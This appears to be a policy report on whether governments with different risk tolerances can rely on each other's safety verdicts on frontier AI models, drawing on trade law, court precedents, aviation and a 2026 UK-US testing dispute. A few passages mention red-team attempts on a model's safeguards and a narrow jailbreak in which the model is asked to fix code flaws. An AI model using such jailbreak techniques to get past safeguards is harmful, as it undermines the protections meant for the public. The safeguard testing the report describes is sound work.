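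| What the standard must do about catastrophic risk | Aim to assess, detect or mitigate it | Aim to assess, detect or mitigate it | Aim to do so in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law |
| What the standard must require on outside audits | Nothing | Nothing | Substantially equivalent or stricter audits |
| Must the developer copy its federal incident reports to the state? | No | Yes | No |

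A developer that wants to use this route tells the state. It then counts as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and if it falls short, it breaks state law. A developer might be free to ignore a guidance document under federal law, but once it has told California that it will follow the document, ignoring it violates SB 53. California and New York must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting their conditions.

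Illinois sets more conditions for accepting a federal standard than California and New York do because the standard could replace more of its requirements. In California and New York, a large developer would still have to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, whatever the federal standard required. In Illinois, the federal standard could replace those duties too, so the state wants it to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists equivalent audits as a separate requirement, alongside incident reporting and mitigation of catastrophic risk.

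No existing federal standard seems to qualify in Illinois, although the law directs the state's emergency management agency to designate at least one. The White House accord provides for external auditors, but its published commitments do not seem to cover incident reporting.

These clauses would not let a state accept even a federal verdict on a particular model. If Congress passed Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the new regulator approved a model for release, that approval would not excuse the developer from any duty in California. If California designated the federal law, the developer could satisfy the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones, whether or not the regulator thought the model was safe.

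The clauses mention only federal standards, so following the EU's Code of Practice does not count as complying with the state laws. Crowell & Moring points out that these laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, wherever the company is based. The firm also cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More foreign companies may therefore have to comply with American state rules as well as their own countries' rules.

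A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is more open to foreign rules. It would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on each model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's Code, or sign an agreement that let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. The bill does not require the models to do well on those tests. Even under this unusually open proposal, Illinois would accept foreign rules and federal testing without accepting anyone's verdict on whether a model is safe.

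### What trade law requires of an importing state

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules for products and the procedures for checking that products comply. Under Article 2.7, a member must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's rules as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, provided it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the objectives of its own. Britain's trade agreement with India repeats this duty almost word for word, according to the UK Government's *UK India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade*.

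Article 6 sets a slightly stronger duty on testing. Whenever possible, members must accept the results of each other's compliance checks, provided they are satisfied that those checks give as much assurance as their own. They can first discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent and likely to remain so.

In both cases, the importing state must be satisfied, and the agreement's preamble recognises that a state may protect people at the level it considers appropriate. In the invented example, State B's rules would allow a model that adds twice as much harm as State A tolerates, so A can consider those rules and conclude that they do not fulfil its objective. A would have a weaker reason to reject the results from B's laboratories, because those results do not depend on B's limit.

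However, the agreement limits what A can refuse. It prohibits rules that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, and it prohibits discrimination between foreign suppliers. If A accepted test results from an ally's laboratories but rejected equally reliable ones from China, China might have grounds to complain, though A could cite national security. No WTO ruling seems to have applied these rules to a frontier model, so this is an inference from how they work for other products.

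### Is an AI model a good, a service or neither?

*From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) explains that the TBT Agreement applies only to goods. Even so, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT Committee in November 2021. China used the committee to object that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that the authorities should not have access to source code. The EU replied that the authorities needed the code to assess high-risk systems and would have to give reasons for requesting it. China later also raised the Act's assessment procedures and penalties.

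The notification does not prove that the agreement covers the Act, since a government might notify a draft as a precaution. It is also weak evidence about frontier models, because the 2021 draft did not yet contain the chapter on general-purpose models.

A "technical regulation" under the agreement must apply to an identifiable product, lay down that product's characteristics and be mandatory. Azevedo reports that the trade lawyer Marta Soprana thinks the AI Act meets all three conditions. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) found that the Act's bans on certain AI systems might conflict with WTO rules on goods and services.

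Azevedo is less certain, because the Act's requirements depend on a system's risk, and it is unclear whether risk is a product characteristic. In a dispute over seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body required a sufficient link between a rule about how something is produced and the characteristics of the product. But in a later case about palm oil, a panel accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel. By that reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

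This argument seems weaker for frontier models, because their providers' duties look more like rules for companies than rules for products. Neither Azevedo nor Soprana's abstract addresses this point directly.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, analyses generative AI under the General Agreement on Trade in Services and rejects the idea that generative AI in general is a good. That agreement puts less pressure on states to recognise foreign decisions than the rules on goods do. Article VII allows a member to recognise licences or certificates that another country has granted to service suppliers, but does not require it to do so. A member that recognises one country's licences must give other interested members a chance to negotiate similar treatment. Article VII also concerns suppliers, such as accountants who qualified abroad, and applying it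 to a verdict on a single model would stretch its meaning.

The same model could fall under different trade rules depending on how the developer releases it. A model inside a robot crosses the border as part of a physical good, while a model that people use through a website looks more like a service. Downloadable weights are harder to classify because the user keeps a copy, as with software on a disc, but nothing physical changes hands. In a University of Geneva thesis, *The WTO in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, Daniele identifies important gaps in both agreements, and Sekine also considers WTO rules ill-suited to AI.

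### Why the EU still refuses hormone-treated beef

The WTO dispute over beef shows what can happen when two sides want different levels of protection and neither gives way. From 1989, the European Community banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. American regulators considered the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. In 1995, the international food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, voted 33 to 29 to adopt standards that allowed five of the six disputed hormones.

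The United States and Canada challenged the ban under the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. This agreement does not cover AI, but its rule on equivalence is stronger than the one in the TBT Agreement. An importing state must accept foreign measures if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection. The United States therefore could not have used this rule to override the European level.

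In January 1998, the Appellate Body confirmed that the Europeans could aim for more protection than the Codex standards provided. They did not have to express the risk as a number, and they could consider how farmers might misuse hormones. But the ban had to be based on a risk assessment. The Europeans lost because their studies had not looked specifically enough at the risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle.

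The EU kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States put 100% duties on Roquefort cheese and other goods. In 2003, the EU adopted a new ban, permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five, citing further scientific work. In 2008, the Appellate Body could not determine whether the new ban complied with WTO rules.

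Under a 2009 agreement between the two sides, the EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States eventually dropped its duties. A 2019 agreement reserved most of the quota for American farmers. The EU did not agree to accept hormone-treated beef in either deal, so American farmers who wanted to sell under the quota had to meet the European standard.

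The dispute was partly about risk tolerance, but European scientists also doubted that there was a safe dose of the hormone oestradiol, while the experts advising Codex thought there was. Still, an adverse ruling, ten years of retaliation and much research did not persuade the EU to rely on the American view. If a similar dispute arose over a frontier model, the practical solution might also be a separate product, such as a version with stronger safeguards for the stricter market. No WTO case on AI has tested this analogy.

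A WTO ruling would probably have even less effect now. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body that cannot decide the case.

### How EU judges stopped the Commission relying on US privacy protection

Although the EU did not want to rely on American protection in the beef dispute, the Commission did want to rely on it for personal data, and the EU's highest court twice stopped the Commission from doing so.

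EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. If the Commission finds a country's protection adequate, companies can send data there without further authorisation. In 2000, the Commission approved transfers to American companies that signed up to the Safe Harbour privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of his data.

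The Court of Justice struck down the approval in October 2015. It held that American protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The Commission also had to check regularly whether its finding was still justified. National data protection authorities had to examine complaints independently even when the Commission had approved the country concerned, but only the Court could annul the approval.

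The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The Court struck it down in July 2020 because US law allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. The US government had appointed an ombudsperson to handle their complaints, but the Court found that this official was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

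President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance in 2022 and created a review court for complaints. The Commission then approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and Latombe appealed. The court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so its judgment did not settle the significance of later changes, such as President Trump's removal of Democratic members from the US privacy oversight board in January 2025.

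These reversals can be expensive for companies. In 2023, the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers that continued after the 2020 ruling.

The AI Act has no procedure for deciding whether another country's AI protections are adequate, and no court seems to have applied the *Schrems* rulings to an AI safety verdict. If the EU created such a procedure, someone would probably ask the Court to require essential equivalence, at least for risks to fundamental rights. The American clearance of Fable 5 would have trouble meeting that standard, because European users had no obvious way to enforce the promises behind it.

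### Can an authority hand its duty to a foreign one?

There is also a more general legal argument against relying on foreign verdicts. When a legislature gives an authority the duty to judge a risk, it expects that authority to make the judgment itself and answer for it. An official who simply adopts a foreign conclusion has not fulfilled that duty. Citizens and companies also cannot hold the foreign officials to account through their own parliament or courts.

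Courts have enforced this idea in several settings:

- In 1970, the English High Court quashed a decision by the housing minister to refuse permission for a gravel pit, because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.
- In 1958, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Meroni* that the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community could not give outside bodies broad discretion over policy. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers.
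- In 2004, a US federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state regulators decide a question that Congress had assigned to the commission. The court thought that federal agencies could take facts and advice from outsiders, but needed permission from Congress to hand over a decision.
- In 2006, the same court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, as binding American law. It saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make such law.

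None of these cases involved AI or a regulator relying on a foreign safety finding, so applying them here is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. The AI Office could probably use AISI's test results for Mythos Preview, because they are evidence. But if the Office closed an investigation only because Washington considered the remaining risk acceptable, a court might well conclude that the Office had not exercised its own judgement.

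The cases limit what officials can do without permission, but legislatures can permit them to rely on another authority's decisions. EU data protection law lets the Commission accept another country's protection as adequate. Article 39 lets the EU authorise foreign assessors, and the three states let developers follow federal standards. A parliament could in principle pass a similar law for verdicts on frontier models.

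Existing laws of this kind still leave some important decisions to domestic authorities. The Commission judges foreign privacy law by the EU's standard and can withdraw its approval. Foreign assessors must check products against EU requirements. An American state decides whether a federal standard is equivalent to its own and can punish a developer that fails to meet it. None of these laws binds a domestic authority to another authority's verdict on a particular product when that verdict applied a lower level of protection. A law that did so for AI would go further, and in the EU it might face the same objections as Safe Harbour.

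The argument is also a little awkward for the EU and the American states, because they already let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. If EU law lets OpenAI make the first judgement about its own model, it is hard to see why the Japanese government's judgement would deserve less respect. The best answer is that the AI Office can demand access to OpenAI's model and fine the company for breaking the rules, but has no such power over the Japanese government.

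British authorities have hardly any duty that they could hand over, because no law requires them to decide whether frontier models are safe enough. This doctrine would probably not stop ministers from announcing that they would follow American verdicts, but they would still lack the power to enforce an unfavourable one.

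## Why do governments resist relying on a foreign verdict?

Even where the law would let ministers follow a foreign verdict, they have political reasons not to. They must answer to their own voters if the model does harm, and they may suspect that the foreign government judged it with its own security or companies in mind. In autumn 2026, Britain and the United States, close allies, fell out over whether British testers could see American models before release, although that should have been easier to agree on than sharing verdicts.

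### The dispute over British testing

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic gave no public explanation. It said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as soon as possible (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). British officials privately feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI still worked closely with companies, including Anthropic.

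On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, and the developers were American companies. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

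The official added that this had "been our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with earlier events that year. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the first week of September. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI and the US government had also both spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. American testers may have finished first each time, but nobody seems to have described this as a rule before September.

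On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House did not immediately explain the change, though The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described it as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work.

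Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since its launch, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days.

Bloomberg's coverage of the dispute mentioned that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a reference to the temporary June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The word "releasing" is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

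Being an ally did not get Britain better treatment under the June order. Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The administration had reportedly not meant to target Britain or Europe, and wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone while officials assessed them.

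The US government did not rely on Britain's work either. AISI and other testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, and according to Anthropic none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The Commerce Department still pulled the model over a much narrower technique.

### Whom do voters blame?

Governments answer to their own voters for harm at home, even if another country judged the AI model safe. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals in Manchester, a British minister would get little sympathy for saying that the US government had cleared it, because British voters can remove the minister but not the US Commerce Secretary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited this accountability when it said that ministers should decide which risks to accept.

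A 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gives this argument some support. The median share of adults who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively was 55%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In the typical country, a minister who adopted an American verdict would therefore be relying on a regulator that most adults did not trust, in place of one that most did.

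The same survey found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. These figures don't measure risk tolerance, because someone can worry about AI's effect on jobs or misinformation and still accept a small chance of a catastrophe, or have few such worries and not accept it. No comparable survey seems to ask people in many countries what probability of a given harm they would accept.

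A government's verdict may also not reflect its own public's attitude. Americans were among the most worried people in the survey, yet their federal government has been reluctant to regulate AI. A foreign government that accepted a US verdict would be accepting the administration's risk tolerance, which may differ from that of American voters.

Accountability doesn't always make governments more cautious. In June, British ministers mostly had to explain why people had lost access to a model. Narayan complained that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain" and called for more "sovereign AI capability". If a British regulator had imposed the same ban, companies that depended on the model would have blamed the British government. Accountability explains why ministers want to make the decision themselves, but not which decision they will make.

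### Does the host state have the wrong incentives?

A developer's home country collects much of the wages, taxes and profits from a model, while the harm can happen anywhere. In the earlier invented example, a model adds $200 million a year in harm. Suppose the home country bears $50 million of this and earns $150 million a year from the model. If its government considered only its own country, it would approve the release. Other countries would bear the remaining $150 million, and they should want the model only if using it is worth more than that to them.

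This could well be true, since foreign customers get something for their money. But the home government has no particular reason to check.

The evidence that host states are too lenient is mixed. On paper at least, the laws in California, New York and Illinois count victims anywhere in the world. In June, the US government was much stricter than Anthropic when it withdrew an American product that, by the company's account, hundreds of millions of people were using. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the government were protecting the developer's income.

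There is better evidence that a host state puts its own security first. The June order concerned threats to American national security. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 &amp; Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a group of US organisations then got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5 returned to the rest of the world. In September, too, the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received new models.

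This order of priorities matters because models like Mythos find flaws in software. An American bank with early access could find and fix weaknesses in its own systems while a British bank waited. If criminals later got hold of a similar model, the British bank would be the easier target. The American government might honestly conclude that a wider release was safe enough because American organisations had had time to prepare, but that conclusion would not hold for Britain.

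### Can a foreign government check the evidence?

Testers keep much of the evidence about AI models' most dangerous abilities secret so that it does not help anyone cause harm, but this leaves a foreign government with little way to tell whether a verdict was careful.

In June, even the developer saw little evidence. Anthropic says the letter ordering it to suspend the two models gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

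Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known something it did not share. But if the company that built the model could not find out, the government of Portugal or Kenya had even less chance.

Britain also keeps details of its testing secret. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, as Parallel Parliament records. Other countries could therefore make the same complaint about British findings.

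Secrecy is less of an obstacle between countries that already share intelligence, as Britain and the United States do. American officials could show British officials a classified test and answer hard questions about it. That would not help most other countries. Sharing also depends on current politics, since the administration that would have to share the secret results is the one that asked companies to withhold the models.

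### Is it safety or industrial policy?

A verdict on an AI model can also help a country's companies or hold back their rivals. A government might clear a domestic model too quickly so that its companies can win customers abroad, or call a foreign model dangerous to keep it out.

American officials talk openly about competition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office made the September request, said a week after Politico's report that the United States had a "significant" lead over China and that companies had to secure their technology to keep it. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, also reports his warning that once governments get directly involved in AI, they tend to "adjust the dials" themselves, which would slow innovation. An official with these priorities could still judge a model honestly, but other governments may wonder how he would decide a close case.

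The administration has also gained influence over who gets the most capable models. In June, citing security, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes needed government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House calls participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagree. Such control would let Washington keep dangerous tools from criminals, but also favour American companies, and a British company left off the list could hardly tell which it was doing.

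Industrial policy does not explain the June ban very well. The ban interrupted a leading American company's business worldwide and gave its customers a reason to look for alternatives. A government that only wanted to promote its AI industry would be unlikely to do this. Security seems the better explanation, although security and economic advantage are hard to separate when officials regard the lead in AI as a security asset.

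Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees it that way. In this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Americans could also point to Britain's commercial interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British market for AI assurance, the business of testing and vouching for AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They want AISI to help British firms win some of this work. If Britain then insisted on British tests for every American model, the US government might reasonably ask whether the tests were meant to ensure safety or to bring business to British firms.

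### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the best precedent for what governments might try with AI, because aviation authorities have relied on each other for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft. Authorities elsewhere then "validate" the certificate without repeating every test, usually by concentrating on new or unusual features and on differences between their rules. Since 2011, an agreement has let the United States and the EU accept much of each other's work.

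The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, approved it within weeks. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. If the sensor failed, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A later review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the documents Boeing submitted had not treated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Foreign authorities relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, and none of the authorities had properly understood the system.

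A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The public learned of the estimate only a year after it was made.

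China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March. For about two days, authorities with access to much the same information about the crash reached opposite verdicts. Some acted on suspicion, while the FAA wanted more data first. Regulators that had relied on the FAA to certify the aircraft did not wait for it to withdraw its approval.

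They were also slower to trust the repaired aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA reviewed the aircraft itself, including with test flights, and approved it in January 2021. EASA let pilots switch off a distracting false warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not allow, and temporarily banned some high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

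Aviation regulators continued to defer to each other after the crashes. The EU and the United States kept their agreement, and the US Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees. EASA said it would look more closely at American designs and do more of its own safety assessment. It did not try to certify every American aircraft from scratch, which would have been very expensive and probably would not have made most of them safer.

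Aviation became extremely safe while authorities were relying on each other's safety verdicts, so the MAX is not a reason for governments to stop doing so altogether. The failure in that case was in the checking of a critical new feature. Close partners can rely on each other for routine matters if they keep enough expertise to examine whatever is new, and enough legal power to act alone when something goes wrong.

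Governments would find it harder to rely on a foreign verdict for AI than for aircraft. International aviation law asks states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates when the requirements behind them meet common minimum standards, and no such standards exist for frontier models. Almost everything important about a new frontier model may be new, in which case examining only the new parts would save a regulator little work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no power to take a model off the British market, whereas the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without US approval.

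### Can a country afford to decide for itself?

Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model. If people in Paraguay use an American model, their government is already depending on the judgement of the developer, or perhaps of American officials. It could refuse foreign verdicts on principle, but it has no verdicts of its own to replace them. For such a country, a published finding from AISI or the EU's AI Office would be a clear improvement, even if it came from a government with a different risk tolerance.

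Britain can test models but makes few of the leading ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a few companies in the United States and China dominate advanced AI, and that it is unclear on what terms Britain will have access to it. This is the basis of the British government's case against a testing law.

On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that if Britain legislated alone, it might lose access to foreign models, including those it needs to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety checks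 on aircraft and medicines.

Reynolds has a point. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer would give up less by skipping Britain. A slow or unpredictable British test could also delay useful products even if no company left.

Having no testing law did not protect Britain's access to models in 2026. Britain lost Fable 5 in June because of an American order, and AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had imposed no legal duties that could have annoyed Anthropic. The EU has had the power to demand access to models since August, and the leading American developers still sell there. But its cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months to get Mythos 5 and did not have Mythos 5.1 when it began testing in September. A law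 would give Britain a right to test models on its market, but it might not help with a model that the US government wanted to keep in the United States.

The Commons committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but still wants the government to define acceptable harm and fill the other gaps in its powers. Reynolds and the committee differ partly because Reynolds is concerned with what Britain might lose by making tests compulsory, while the committee is concerned with who should decide how much risk the public bears. If ministers avoid a law to keep access, they are also deciding to accept the risk of whatever developers release and Washington allows. The committee could fairly ask them to defend that decision in Parliament.

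The government hopes to avoid this choice through international agreement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to agree on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has not ruled out introducing British protections before the talks finish. In August, Narayan told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that the government would consider regulation if it seemed a useful way to keep its insight into frontier AI. At the time, he could say that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model, but a month later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access.

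## What kinds of partial deference could work with different thresholds?

Governments with different risk tolerances can still rely on each other for part of a safety assessment. In the most limited form, they accept each other's test data and make every later judgement themselves, as many have done with chemicals since 1981. The most ambitious plans would have them agree on common thresholds for frontier models.

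### Accepting the data and judging the risk at home

Before a company sells a new pesticide, regulators want studies of whether it poisons fish, causes cancer in rats or builds up in the soil. Some of these studies take years. If every country insisted on its own, companies would have to repeat the same expensive experiments on many more animals.

The members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, avoid this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A member must accept another member's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed both an OECD test guideline, which covers such things as doses and the number of animals, and Good Laboratory Practice. Good Laboratory Practice requires one named person to take responsibility for the study, separate staff to check the work, and the laboratory to keep the raw data.

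Government inspectors visit the laboratories, and the OECD sends inspectors from other countries to check that each country's inspections are good enough. A regulator that doubts a study can ask the laboratory's own government to audit it. Some non-members, including India and Brazil, also take part. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its work on chemicals saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year, largely through this system.

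The receiving state still decides how much of the chemical its people will encounter and how much is too much. The EU withdrew approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it could not be sure that groundwater everywhere would stay below 0.1 micrograms per litre, its limit for any single pesticide. The United States still allows atrazine, and its limit for drinking water is 3 micrograms per litre, thirty times as high. The EU and the United States can accept each other's laboratory data despite these different limits.

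An AI version would work in much the same way. If AISI tested a model in London, Canada would accept the scores without repeating the test, then estimate the risk to Canadians and decide whether to tolerate it. But governments are not ready to promise this, because there are no settled test guidelines. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) points out that evaluation methods are developing faster than formal standards, so a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore can't simply reuse a report written for the EU's AI Office. It adds that there are few qualified evaluators.

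Unlike a chemical such as atrazine, an AI model can change overnight if its developer updates it, gives it new tools or weakens its filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. AISI also has to keep some of its tasks secret because models could learn them in advance, whereas chemical regulators can publish their methods in full without affecting the results.

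Models with downloadable weights might be the best place to start. The file stays the same once it is public, so two institutes can use a checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that they are testing the same model. They also don't need the developer's permission to test it. The results would still be of little use for judging versions that users have modified.

Even this modest arrangement would fail if governments withheld their results. A Canadian official cannot use American data that CAISI is not allowed to publish or share.

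### When could a state accept a clearance?

A state could go further and accept some foreign clearances. Whether this is safe depends on which state is stricter. In the earlier example, State A tolerates up to $100 million a year in added harm and State B tolerates up to $500 million. If they agree on how to estimate harm, each state's decision gives the other some information about the model.

| Decision | Estimated harm | What the other state can conclude |
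|---|---|---|
| A clears the model | At most $100 million | B can accept it |
| A refuses it | More than $100 million | B can't tell |
| B clears it | At most $500 million | A can't tell |
| B refuses it | More than $500 million | A should refuse it too |

A more tolerant state can therefore accept a stricter state's clearances, and a stricter state can accept a more tolerant state's refusals. When the stricter state refuses a system or the more tolerant state clears one, the other state still needs to make its own assessment.

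Real governments care about several risks at once, which makes clearances harder to accept. Suppose A has a lower limit for extortion than B but ignores the manipulation of voters, which B counts. B can't rely on A's clearance because it doesn't cover manipulation, and A can't rely on B's because B tolerates more extortion. A state can safely accept a clearance only if the clearing state is at least as strict on every risk the receiving state covers and both are considering the same release condition.

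This rule is hard to meet. Suppose two states each set limits for the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and a separate coin toss decides which state is stricter on each risk. The chance that one particular state is stricter on all four is 1 in 16, and the chance that either of them is stricter on all four is 1 in 8. Real governments are probably more consistent than this, since a cautious one tends to be cautious about most things. But each risk added to the list makes it less likely that one government is stricter on all of them.

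A government can refuse a model because of a single risk. If B refuses a model because of extortion alone, A should refuse it too, whatever B thinks about manipulation. But A has no reason to follow a refusal based on manipulation, because A doesn't count that harm. Governments should therefore say which risk led them to refuse a model, so that others know whether the refusal applies to them.

B can rely on A's verdict if B plans a more restricted release than the one A assessed. If A clears a model for everyone to use through a public service, B can accept that verdict for vetted users, because vetting should only reduce the harm. B could not conclude from it that the weights were safe to publish.

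Comparing the official limits isn't enough, however. Suppose B keeps the threefold safety margin from the earlier example, which lowers its effective limit to about $167 million. Suppose also that the same model would do twice as much harm in B as in A, because B has more poorly defended firms. A model that A cleared at $100 million would then do $200 million of harm in B, which is above B's effective limit. B would be wrong to accept the clearance, even though its official limit is five times A's.

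A's choice of baseline can cause a similar error. If A subtracts the $180 million in harm that a rival's model already adds, it could clear a model that adds up to $280 million in total under its $100 million limit. A third state with a $200 million limit on total harm would look more tolerant than A, but it could not safely accept A's clearance.

This kind of deference is also one-sided. Two states can safely accept all of each other's clearances only if they are equally strict in practice. Otherwise, the more tolerant state benefits from the stricter state's testing, while the stricter state can rely only on the other's refusals and might reasonably ask for money or staff in return.

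The rule would fail today mainly because governments have not published the limits it compares, so none can show that another's limits are at least as strict as its own.

Governments could start by treating a foreign refusal to clear a model as a reason to review it themselves. They would have to watch for refusals meant to keep out a competitor's product. But a government that follows a mistaken refusal for a few weeks only loses some useful work from the model, while following a mistaken clearance may get people hurt, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

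### Testing together and deciding separately

Governments can also produce the evidence jointly. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025), a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists ways for AISI and the EU's AI Office to work together. It sorts activities by how closely the two should cooperate: doing the work jointly, coordinating separate work, keeping each other informed, or staying apart.

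They split work on risk thresholds across all four levels. The institutions would jointly research how to measure risks and set thresholds, align their methods so that each could recognise the other's measurements, and share related research. Each would then set its own thresholds according to domestic priorities and risk tolerance. Thurnherr and colleagues describe such choices as political decisions rather than scientific assessments.

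In a joint test of an AI model's hacking ability, British and European officials would agree in advance on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring. They would share one set of results, and perhaps one estimate of how much the model would help a criminal group. They could still reach opposite verdicts, but no longer because of differences in testing.

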